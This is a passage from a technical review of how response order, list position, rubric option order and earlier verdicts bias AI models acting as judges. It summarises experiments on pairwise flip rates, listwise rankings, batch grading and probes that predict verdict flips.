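Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem almost unaffected by order on the two established benchmarks, yet they changed about a quarter to a third of their verdicts on the advertisements. Order probably matters more when a judge finds the two responses close in quality. Both models matched the correct label on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, and a judge that sees an error in one response won't find the pair close. Llama 3.3 70B matched the label on only 66%, and its flip rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench. Ad placement has no correct answer, so even the stronger judges may find those pairs close.

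GPT-5.4 flipped up to 23% of its verdicts on the advertisements, but the flips nearly cancelled out, so slot A still won 49% of the time.

Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum wherever a model allowed it, so the same judges may behave differently when they reason at length. They also report how far slot A's share of wins departs from one half. For Qwen3-8B, that departure (0.192) is larger than the flip rate (0.189), which is impossible under the formula above if a judge always picks a winner. Ties may be the cause, since they lower slot A's share of wins even when neither slot has an advantage, so the flip rates are safer to compare.

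*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that the share of comparisons in which the newer GPT-5.5 chose a response displaying citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the sides in reviews of coding agents and found that all five of its overall metrics still favored the same agent. Neither result gives a flip rate, because many verdicts can flip in opposite directions while the average barely changes.

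### Which slot wins

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders and answer with a single letter. They then sorted the cases where the order affected the verdict.

| Judge | Order-driven cases | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
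| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

When the same slot won both times, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of 795 cases, and GPT-4o-mini chose it in 273 of 300 (91%).

Yagubyan reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, a preference for the first response. The model compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question and in random order, and the first answer won the majority of comparisons for 21 questions. This evidence is weaker than it appears from the summary data because the sample is small and the paper uses the letter A both for the first position and for one fixed response. Part of the apparent preference for first place may therefore be a preference for that response's text.

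But there is firmer evidence that GPT-4o-mini can favor either position. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested it in *Fragile Preferences* alongside two other models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model to choose the stronger of two résumés or the better of two wall colors for a child's room, and sorted the options into four tiers of quality. In both tasks, every model favored the first option when both were very good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which the preference switched varied. For example, GPT-4o-mini favored the first color in the top two tiers, but the first résumé only in the top tier.

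Factors other than quality can also change the direction of the bias. In *JEV versus LLMs*, one model had nearly the same flip rate in two studies, 8.8% and 8.5%, but it leaned towards the second statement in one and towards neither in the other. Different judges can also lean in different directions on the same material. Gondara and colleagues measured a slot bias b of −0.33, towards slot B, for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89, towards slot A, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

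Ai and colleagues tested eight recent judges on overall preference. Six leaned towards the version shown second, Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the one shown first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean.

An apparent preference for a position may partly be a preference for its label, because the first response is usually called A and the second B, even when the responses are swapped. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with arbitrary labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, but a clear preference often remained. Small changes in the prompt's wording or the label style could change the preference by 5 to 10 points.

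The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge, the task and the prompt. GPT-4o-mini favors the second slot when comparing summaries but the first when comparing excellent résumés, so a first-slot bonus based on the summary results would make the bias worse on those résumés.

If candidates are assigned to slots in a fixed order, a judge that prefers one slot will systematically favor some candidates. Gondara and colleagues compared every pair of candidates for a prompt once, always placing the one listed earlier in slot A, so the first-listed candidate was always in slot A and the last-listed always in slot B. Listing order had almost no relation to quality, so with four candidates, each would have won about 25% of the time if position had no effect. Nemotron chose the first-listed candidate in 67.5% of cases, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed in 44.6%.

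### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

An order effect does little harm if the judge has no preference between the two responses and uses their order only to break the tie. It is more serious if the order makes the judge choose a response it would otherwise rank lower. Swapping the responses once and judging them again can't distinguish these cases, because in both cases the judge picks the same position twice.

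Yin and colleagues separated them by changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it samples answers according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can show a slight preference that temperature 0 hides.

They illustrate this with a judge that values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1 and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0:

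- With a first, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1.
- With b first, b wins by 5.3 to 5.

The judge appears to have no preference, although it values b more. Suppose temperature 1 adds random noise to the first option's value, spread evenly between −0.4 and +0.4. When a is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When b is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, b wins (37.5% + 87.5%) / 2 = 62.5% of the comparisons, which reveals the judge's preference for b.

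The example also shows why close pairs flip more often. At temperature 0, the order decides the outcome only when the difference in value is smaller than the bonus. If b were worth 5.3, it would win in either place.

On this basis, Yin and colleagues divide preferences into three classes:

- Robust: the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0, and it wins more than half of the samples at temperature 1.
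- Fragile: the slot decides at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half of the samples at temperature 1 when each order appears equally often.
- Indifferent: the slot decides at temperature 0, and each option wins half of the samples at temperature 1.

They tested one pair of colors per tier for each of the three models, twelve in all. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair. At temperature 1, the models had a statistically significant preference for one color in eight of the twelve pairs, so in those pairs the order had overridden a preference rather than broken a tie. The results for résumés were similar, and in one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

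The 98% figure doesn't show how common order effects are, because Yin and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which neither color won consistently. The boundary between fragile and indifferent also depends on the amount of data, since with enough samples even a slight preference is detectable. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 means the less favored résumé still won 40% of the time. The experiment shows that order can reverse a real preference in these models, but most of the preferences it reversed may have been weak.

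Gondara and colleagues had each judge make 4,000 comparisons of a response with itself, where the correct verdict is a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie in 95.8% of them and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%. Nemotron did so in only 42.3%, and its average verdict was +0.92 in favor of slot A, almost the same as the bias it showed between different responses.

For the other two judges, the effect appeared mainly when the responses differed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* similarly found that judges always declared a tie between identical plain texts, in both orders, but showed order effects once one of the responses displayed citations. Perhaps position affects the verdict only when the responses differ in content. A simpler possibility is that position always has a small effect, which is too weak to prevent a tie when the texts are identical but can change the verdict when they are close.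 In either case, passing a test with identical responses doesn't show that a judge is free of position effects.

### Signs of a flip before the verdict

Shaik and colleagues looked for signs inside the model that a judge's verdict would flip if the two responses were swapped. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. They recorded these numbers for the responses in their original order, just before the judge wrote its verdict. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict whether the verdict would flip. The probe received no information from the swapped comparison.

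Shaik and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 534 JudgeBench pairs, and the models' verdicts flipped on 32% to 50% of them. They scored each probe by how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen flipping pair than to a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.62 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. When they applied the same probes to MT-Bench without retraining, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.85.

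A probe could succeed just by detecting that the judge was unsure or about to choose a particular response. Shaik and colleagues therefore built a baseline predictor from the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two verdict labels, the lengths of the responses and the choice itself. The probes beat this baseline by 0.06 to 0.11 for every judge. They also beat it when the comparison included only pairs with the same choice.

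If flips were only tie-breaking by an undecided judge, the gap between the two verdict labels should predict them well. The gap alone scored 0.74 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.52 for Llama, barely above chance. It is an imperfect measure of indecision because it already includes any effect of position, but the probes clearly detect something beyond it.

The sensitivity to order is thus detectable before the judge writes the verdict. It could have arisen while the judges read the responses or while they reasoned about them, because they wrote a brief explanation and a confidence score before the point of recording. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the detected information to reach its verdict. To locate the cause, researchers would have to alter the internal signal and see whether the flips disappear.

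### People comparing the same pairs

Ai and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with people, who read the same kind of advertisement pairs in random order. When people chose a winner, they picked the left-hand version 50.8% of the time with labeled ads and 50.9% without labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the first version of these pairs 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. People had almost no side preference on average, though individuals' opposite preferences could have partly canceled out. Ai and colleagues didn't measure how often a person would change their choice if the order were swapped.

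Feng and colleagues ran an order swap with people on a sample of 50 questions. The human verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs, about twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, and on 33.2% of hard pairs, about 1.3 times its rate. But the researchers gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could remember a previous answer. The human figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people and can't show that a single person depends on order more than a good AI judge does.

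The advantage of a given position also varies with the setting in human panels. Calibration hurts good performers who go early and helps poor ones, but Yin and colleagues found the reverse in the résumé and color experiments, where going first helped good options and hurt poor ones.

Calibration may not apply to pairwise comparisons, since a judge that has read both responses has no reason to hold back a high grade. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare options with a standard learned in training, and that being first helps an option above that standard and hurts one below it. They did not test this explanation directly.

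## Position in a list of three or more responses

A pair of responses has two possible orders, so a researcher can test both. Three responses have six orders, five have 120 and seven have 5,040, so studies of listwise judging usually test a random sample. Moving one response can also change which responses are next to it, so researchers average over many arrangements to isolate the effect of its position.

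Listwise judges also differ in how they output a ranking. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), which fine-tunes search-ranking models to be less sensitive to position, distinguishes two methods. Some models write out the whole ranking label by label, so each label becomes context for the next. Others produce a single label, and the system ranks all the candidates by the probabilities the model gave their labels at that step.

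### Measuring slots and measuring pairs

The simplest measure is how often the response in each slot comes first. With K responses in random order, each slot should produce the winner 1/K of the time, or 20% for a list of five. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, extend this to the top k places and call it *exposure*:

Eₖ(p) = probability that the item in slot p ranks in the top k

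If position has no average effect, this equals k/K for every slot.

Another measure is the correlation between a response's slot and its final rank. Since rank 1 is the best, a positive correlation means later responses do worse. But the correlation detects only a steady trend. A judge that always ranks the middle of three responses first and orders the other two at random has a correlation of zero.

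As with slot A's share of wins in pairs, both measures can look even while individual preferences keep changing. To detect such changes, a researcher can take two responses i and j from the list and count how often i beats j over M shuffles:

q(i, j) = (number of shuffles in which i ranks above j) / M

A value of 0 or 1 means the pair never changes order, and 0.5 means each response wins half the time. Researchers often compare whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.6 means 80% of the pairs keep their order.

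### Equal slots, unstable verdicts

Suppose two judges rank the three responses from the seasons example. Each judge sees them in three orders, so that each response appears once in each position.

| Order shown | Stable judge's ranking | Winning slot | Unstable judge's ranking | Winning slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, short, padded | Full, short, padded | 1 | Full, short, padded | 1 |
| Padded, full, short | Full, short, padded | 2 | Short, padded, full | 3 |
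| Short, padded, full | Full, short, padded | 3 | Padded, full, short | 2 |

Both judges rank the response in each slot first once, second once and third once. Exposure is equal, and the correlation between slot and rank is zero. Yet the unstable judge picks a different winner in each of the three orders and reverses every pair at least once. It ranks full above short in two of the orders, short above padded in two, and padded above full in two, so no single ranking fits all three majority preferences.

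Bito and colleagues had three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, rank films or books for a user, with 20 shuffles of each list. They read the rankings from the label probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and any change came from the order of the list. For lists of 25 items, the average Kendall's τ between rankings from different shuffles was 0.58 to 0.70, which means that the models ranked 15% to 21% of pairs in the opposite order from one shuffle to another.

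They then tried several corrections, one of which estimates the model's slot preferences in advance and adjusts for them. When Llama ranked films, this correction made exposure flatter across the slots. It also improved another common measure, the share of lists with a relevant film in the top five, from 55.6% to 59.2%. But τ fell from 0.64 to 0.12, so about 44% of pairs changed order between shuffles. The rankings probably became less stable because the correction is estimated only from the item the model ranks first in each shuffle, which gives little information about the order of the rest.

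Bito and colleagues also measured how much q changes when the two items move between the beginning, middle and end of the list. Without correction, the average gap between the highest and lowest value for a pair was 0.39 to 0.54. This probably overstates the effect. Two items can occupy nine combinations of regions, so 20 shuffles leave only about two observations for each, and with so few, the highest and lowest values would be far apart even by chance. Kendall's τ doesn't have this problem. The study covers recommendations by small models, so its percentages may not apply to strong judges of written responses, but the difference between equal exposure and stable preferences applies to any ranking.

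### The middle, the bottom, or hardly any effect

Yin and colleagues extended their color and résumé experiments to three options of similar quality. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color in the second-lowest quality tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the lowest tier. GPT-4o-mini also favored the middle résumé in three of four tiers. In one color tier, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle option and split its choices evenly between the first and last. As with pairs, the preference generally shifted to later positions as quality fell.

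Yin and colleagues call the preference for the middle option a *centrality bias*. But in the tier where GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three colors, it also favored the second of two. The middle of three options is also the second, so the experiment can't show whether the model favors the middle position or the second position.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, found a much larger effect while choosing a judging method. A model wrote five texts at five intended levels of humor or persuasiveness, and a judge saw all five at once, in random order, and ranked them. The table shows how often the judge ranked the first text shown as the lowest, which would be about 20% of the time without a position effect.

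| Quality ranked | Other quality in the texts | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | Not specified | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Persuasiveness | Not specified | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Humor | Persuasiveness, at random levels | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Persuasiveness | Humor, at random levels | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Humor | Persuasiveness, same level in all five | 38.9% | 72.5% |
| Persuasiveness | Humor, same level in all five | 20.5% | 48.3% |

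The first four rows are based on 75 lists each, so values such as 16% could be due to chance, but Qwen's range from 4% to 72.5% is far too wide for that. Labroo and colleagues abandoned listwise ranking and instead compared the texts in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders.

A newer judge had hardly any preference between slots. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank answers from five versions of a small Llama model. It ranked the answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers randomly shuffled each time. Across these 15,000 rankings, each slot's share of first places ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between slot and rank was 0.047, a slight advantage for early answers. With so many rankings, even these small differences are too large to be chance.

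The verdicts were less stable than one would expect from the slot shares. The average τ between rankings of the same answers was 0.776, so about 11% of pairs changed order. Agreement on the winner was 0.710, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement is about 20%, two rankings of the same five answers had different winners nearly a quarter of the time.

Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, since Sana and colleagues reshuffled the answers for every ranking. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) includes the control their study lacked. Averaging a judge's verdicts over different orders made its choice of the most factual response more reliable, while averaging repeated verdicts in one order gave little or no comparable benefit. So order caused some of the judge's errors, at least in that task.

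### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 may have chosen each position about equally often because it is much newer and more capable than the judges in the other experiments. But the studies also used different tasks, and none gave the same lists to old and new judges.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. Qwen 72B went from rarely ranking the first text lowest to usually doing so when only the texts changed, so the judge alone doesn't determine the effect. The difference in quality probably matters too. For pairs, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that position effects are strongest when the responses are close in quality. The color and résumé experiments fit this, since they used similar options.

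This explanation fits the other two studies less well. The texts in Labroo and colleagues' experiment were meant to differ clearly in the trait the judge ranked, yet the effect was sometimes huge. The four trained models in Sana and colleagues' study were close in overall quality, with win rates of 52% to 62% against each other in the reported comparisons, but the effect was small. Neither result refutes the explanation, because a small model may fail to produce five distinct levels of humor, and two models of similar average quality can give very different answers to the same question.

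The output format could explain part of Qwen's behavior. In Labroo and colleagues' experiment, the judge wrote its list with the lowest-ranked text first. Qwen may have tended to start its list with the first text in the prompt. If so, the same habit would favor that text when the judge is asked to list the best text first. Running the experiment with both output orders would test this.

### Ranking directly or through pairs

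A judge can rank a list immediately or compare every pair in it first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both methods with a 2024 version of GPT-4o on lists of six or seven responses. In the second method, the prompt listed all the pairs in random order. The judge wrote a verdict for each pair (21 verdicts for seven responses), without an explanation, and then a final ranking.

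The first figure in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the reference label, counting a tie as half an agreement. The second is how strongly the responses' relative positions correlate with the verdict, where 0 means no linear position effect.

| Source of the verdict | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair verdicts | 80.4%, 0.086 | 62.1%, 0.079 | 80.8%, 0.033 |
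| Ranking after the pair verdicts | 82.2%, 0.092 | 62.4%, 0.100 | 83.7%, 0.041 |
| Direct ranking | 86.1%, 0.118 | 69.9%, 0.105 | 86.8%, 0.056 |

Direct ranking was the most accurate method on all three datasets, but it also had the strongest position effect, favoring earlier responses. The Nectar accuracies are weak evidence because the reference labels came from GPT-4o's own pairwise verdicts. The methods rank in the same order by accuracy on the other two datasets, which have independent labels.

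Wang and colleagues suggest that the pair verdicts hurt accuracy in the same way written reasoning sometimes does, because once the judge has put a judgment in writing, its weaker preferences no longer affect the result. Ties also lower the score of the pair verdicts, but they can't explain why the final ranking that followed was less accurate than a direct one, since the judge had to break ties in both rankings.

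The position effects were small in every case. Because the responses were in random order, the accuracy of direct ranking already reflects any errors caused by its stronger position effect. For this judge, comparing the pairs first reduced the position effect slightly but lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### The order of options inside a rubric

A pointwise judge also chooses from a list when it scores with a *rubric*, which describes what each score means. A five-point rubric, for example, gives it five options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of those options affects the score. They had six open-weight judges score each text under ten orderings of the rubric, with every score appearing twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever score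 the text deserved.

When judging summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma 3 27B favored the last option, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. The prompts were the same, so the direction of the bias depended on the model.

Telling judges to ignore the order left the position effect almost unchanged, and writing the rubric as prose made it about 20% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third. For most judges, rubrics with three or five points produced less bias than those with two or nine.

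Xu and colleagues tested whether this affects which response is chosen. They ranked four candidates per prompt by average score over ten judgments, once using the ten balanced orders and once repeating the usual order ten times. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average preference for any position, it differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

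These percentages may include many broken ties. Repeating the usual order at temperature 0 gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several of the four candidates will often share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. The averaged scores matched human ratings detectably better than scores from the repeated order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and detectably worse in none, so the differences weren't just noise. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

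A criterion's position in a list can also affect its score when a judge scores one text on several criteria in the same prompt. Xu and colleagues found this effect in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, between Qwen3.5-9B's average scores for one criterion in its best and worst positions. The judge writes the scores one after another, so earlier scores may contribute to the difference.

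### Comparison with the human curve

People who memorize a list typically recall the first and last items best. Llama 3 8B similarly favors the first and last colors in a list, while GPT-4o-mini favors the middle one. Yin and colleagues know of no earlier report of people preferring the middle option. Position effects also differ between human panels. Later singers do better in song contests, but the *Bake Off* judges favored the first dish.

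Forgetting is also unlikely to cause position effects in an AI judge, because every response is still in its context when it writes the ranking. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model recognized words from 12-word lists perfectly at every position. The contrast with humans is limited, because people's recognition also depends less on position than their recall does.

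The direction in which a model processes text may matter more. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two models to recall lists. The one that read only from left to right recalled the earliest items almost perfectly and usually began with the first. The other, a T5 model that reads the whole list in both directions before answering, showed no such advantage for early items. If the same mechanism affects judging, it could contribute to GPT-4o's slight preference for early responses and Qwen's apparent tendency to start its output with the first text. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini prefers the middle color or why Gemma prefers the last option in a rubric.

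## How one response affects the score of the next

In batch scoring, the judge gives each response its own grade, and all of them could deserve the same one, whereas in a ranking one response can only move up if another moves down. If a response in a batch scores lower when it follows a strong one, the judge's standard has shifted. This makes batch scoring the closest AI counterpart to the grant and job interviews, where candidates received lower ratings after a strong predecessor.

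### Grades after a strong or weak run

People who assess search results tend to rate a document more generously after a series of poor ones. Researchers call this *threshold priming*, because the early documents seem to set the threshold for judging later ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four language models for the same effect.

The judges graded how well passages answered a search query, from 0 for an unrelated passage to 3 for one that contains the exact answer. Human assessors had already graded the same passages. In each trial, Chen, Liu and colleagues put the same four or eight test passages, which had a human grade of 2, into two batches. The test passages came after passages with a human grade of 3 in one batch and 0 in the other. A judge with a fixed standard would have graded the test passages the same in both batches. The experiment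 covered ten queries, with 20 trials each.

For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4o gave the test passages an average grade of 1.74 after four irrelevant passages and 0.88 after four excellent ones. The table shows how much lower the average grade was after the excellent passages, across all ten queries.

| Passages in the run, then test passages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
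|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4, then 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 8, then 8 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Both GPT models graded the same passages about half a point lower after the strong run, and the effect was weaker in Llama 2 13B. The largest Llama model showed the effect only in the shortest batches. In the longest batches, it gave significantly higher grades after the strong run for five queries and significantly lower grades for two, so it had no clear tendency.

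The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the trials reused passages. One query had only 15 passages with a human grade of 2, yet 20 trials drew from them. The agreement between queries is more convincing, since GPT-4o gave lower grades after the strong run than after the weak one for at least nine of the ten queries in every setup. But the judges never graded the test passages alone, so the experiment can't show whether the strong run lowered the grades, the weak run raised them, or both.

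In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to imitate a person with, for example, high openness or low neuroticism. They tested ten personalities on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, using 49 queries and eight setups per model. For each personality, they counted the setups in which the gap between the two batches was smaller than with the ordinary prompt.

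Low neuroticism reduced the gap in six of the eight setups for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. The personalities themselves probably don't explain these results. With Llama 3 8B, the gap shrank in 60 of the 80 comparisons, and both high and low neuroticism reduced it, so the extra text may have mattered more than the trait. With GPT-3.5, it shrank in only 27 of 80. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better grading, because the study didn't measure accuracy and a judge that gives every passage the same grade has no gap.

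### Verdicts in shuffled batches

Li and Ding tested three newer judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each read 30 research proposals in one prompt and accepted or rejected them one after another. Li and Ding ran this 200 times with the same proposals in a new random order each time, which gave 6,000 verdicts per judge.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. This difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9) appeared throughout the batch. The other two judges showed similar patterns.

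Part of this gap could arise even if the judge ignored the earlier responses and its verdicts on them. Suppose a judge always accepts the full and padded responses from the seasons example and always rejects the short one. After it accepts the full response, one acceptable and one unacceptable response remain, so it accepts the next response 50% of the time. After it rejects the short response, only acceptable ones remain, so it accepts the next response 100% of the time.

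This happens because each item appears only once per batch, and it matters less in long batches. If a judge always accepts the same M of 30 proposals, the chance that the next one is acceptable is (M − 1)/29 after an acceptance and M/29 after a rejection. The gap is therefore 1/29, or 3.4 points. Real judges sometimes change their minds about a proposal. If the judge accepts each proposal with its own fixed probability p, regardless of context, the expected gap is

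gap = Var(p) / [29 × p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of the 30 probabilities and Var(p) is their variance. The variance can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so the gap can't exceed 1/29. Shuffling alone explains at most 3.4 of Gemini's 6.4 points. Even the lower end of the interval, 3.9, is above that limit.

### A formula for the sequence

Li and Ding describe the judges with a statistical model that adds up several influences on a verdict. It works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection:

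log-odds of acceptance = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + u

- θ is the quality of the proposal, as this judge sees it.
- Y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, while Y₂ and Y₃ record the verdicts two and three places back. Each β is the effect of an acceptance at that distance.
- F is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 for all others, so γ is the effect of going first.
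- u is the leniency of the judge in this particular batch.

Accepting one response made all three judges less likely to accept the next. Of the earlier verdicts, only the most recent affected Gemini's decision, while each of the last three clearly affected Claude's. The best statistical model of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions also included the last three verdicts, but the second most recent had no clear effect.

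The estimates of β₁ are −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude, and Claude's β₂ and β₃ are −0.38 and −0.31. Suppose a proposal has a 70% chance of acceptance when the last three verdicts were rejections. If the most recent verdict was an acceptance instead, the chance falls to 58% for Gemini and 45% for Claude. If all three were acceptances, it falls to 29% for Claude.

Gemini's drop of 12 points for this proposal is almost twice the average gap in the raw data. One reason is that the average includes proposals that Gemini nearly always accepts or nearly always rejects, whose chances of acceptance hardly change. Another is that acceptances tend to follow acceptances in a lenient batch, which hides some of the effect.

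Leniency varied most for GPT-5.4-mini. In a batch one standard deviation more lenient than usual, it would accept about 75% of the proposals it normally accepts half the time. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so this variation must come from their order or from randomness in the model's output.

The effect of going first also differs between judges. In a simulation with six nearly equal proposals, the formula fitted to Claude gave acceptance rates of 91% for the first proposal, 42% for the second and just over half for the later ones. The formula fitted to Gemini gave 66% for the first and about 69% for the others.

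Li and Ding tested their fitted formulas by simulating verdicts and comparing them with the judges' verdicts on 100 new batches of the same proposals. They measured how often one verdict followed another at a distance of one, two or three places, and 34 of the 36 rates fell within the predicted 95% intervals. The formulas therefore describe these three judges well on this task. The close fit doesn't show that a judge reaches its verdicts by adding up the terms in the formula, and other tasks may need different coefficients.

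### Grading with and without a chat history

Some grading setups present items one at a time in a single long conversation instead of in a batch. The judge grades each item before receiving the next, so, as with an interviewer who sees candidates in turn, it has access to the earlier items but not the later ones.

In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded each report in a fresh conversation, then all 50 in one conversation in alphabetical order by file name, and again in reverse order. They repeated each condition three times and averaged the grades.

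Grok's grades with a history differed from its grades without one by more than chance would explain, in both alphabetical and reverse order. The overall level of the grades did not differ clearly between the two orders, but the students were ranked differently. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the grades given without a history was 0.37 for alphabetical order and 0.51 for the reverse. When Grok repeatedly graded all 180 reports from the course without a history, agreement between single runs was at least 0.67. So random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although the two samples differed in size.

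The evidence that history made the grades worse is weak. Of the reports that human graders had given a B or lower, 41.7% were in Grok's bottom fifth when it graded each report alone, compared with 33.3% and 25% when it graded with a history. These are all multiples of one twelfth, so they probably represent five, four and three reports out of twelve. The study doesn't report whether a strong report lowered the next one's grade, and two fixed orders are too few to test that.

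In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, after a prepared history of 5 to 50 exchanges in which about 90% of the answers were the same. With this history, a model's most common answer differed from its answer without one in 15.3% of cases. Five exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. In a smaller test with two models, 50 exchanges about unrelated facts had much less effect than 50 balanced judgments, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

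The results show that earlier answers affect later ones, but the direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards the answer that dominates the history, which would be assimilation. But such a pull would be positive under the study's formula, and the average after mostly negative histories is negative. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a higher probability after a mostly negative history than after none, which also points away from assimilation.

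Overall agreement with human graders is a poor way to detect such changes. *SEFORA* (2026), which compares feedback comments on student essays, found that a judge agreed with people about as well when it scored 50 pairs of comments in one request as when it scored each pair separately. Xie and Alanwar also found only small changes in how well batched grades separated good items from bad ones. Yet moving the same items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short student answers. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Some items moved up and others down, so the average hardly changed. On an easier task, guessing the star rating of a review, new batches changed less than 4% of decisions.

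### Contrast, alternation or a quota

A lower score after a strong response could come from contrast or from *alternation*, a tendency to switch verdicts whatever the responses are like. A judge that alternates would also reject more often after an acceptance. Language models show this tendency even when there is nothing to judge. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), each of GPT-4's simulated coin flips tended to be the opposite of the one before. The human parallel is the gambler's fallacy, which is one explanation for why asylum judges alternate their decisions.

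Li and Ding's formula can't separate the effect of earlier verdicts from the effect of the earlier proposals' quality, because it includes only the verdicts. Better proposals are accepted more often, so an acceptance is also a sign that the previous proposal was good, and β would reflect either effect.

Among the grant interviewers, a second yes vote added nothing to the effect of the last one, which was evidence against the gambler's fallacy. With Claude, the second and third acceptances do add to the effect, which is some evidence for alternation. But a judge that compares each proposal with several recent ones would show the same pattern, so this isn't decisive.

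A third possibility is a *quota*, in which the judge tends to accept a certain share of each batch. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 6% to 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1% to 14% of GPT-5-mini's.

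In the four reviews where at most 17% of the studies were relevant, Llama's inclusion rate rose by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points when it saw studies in batches. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, its rate fell by 25 points. GPT-5-mini's rate also fell in that review, by 11 points, but showed no consistent direction in the others. Hida and colleagues suggest that the models may drift towards a mid-range inclusion rate.

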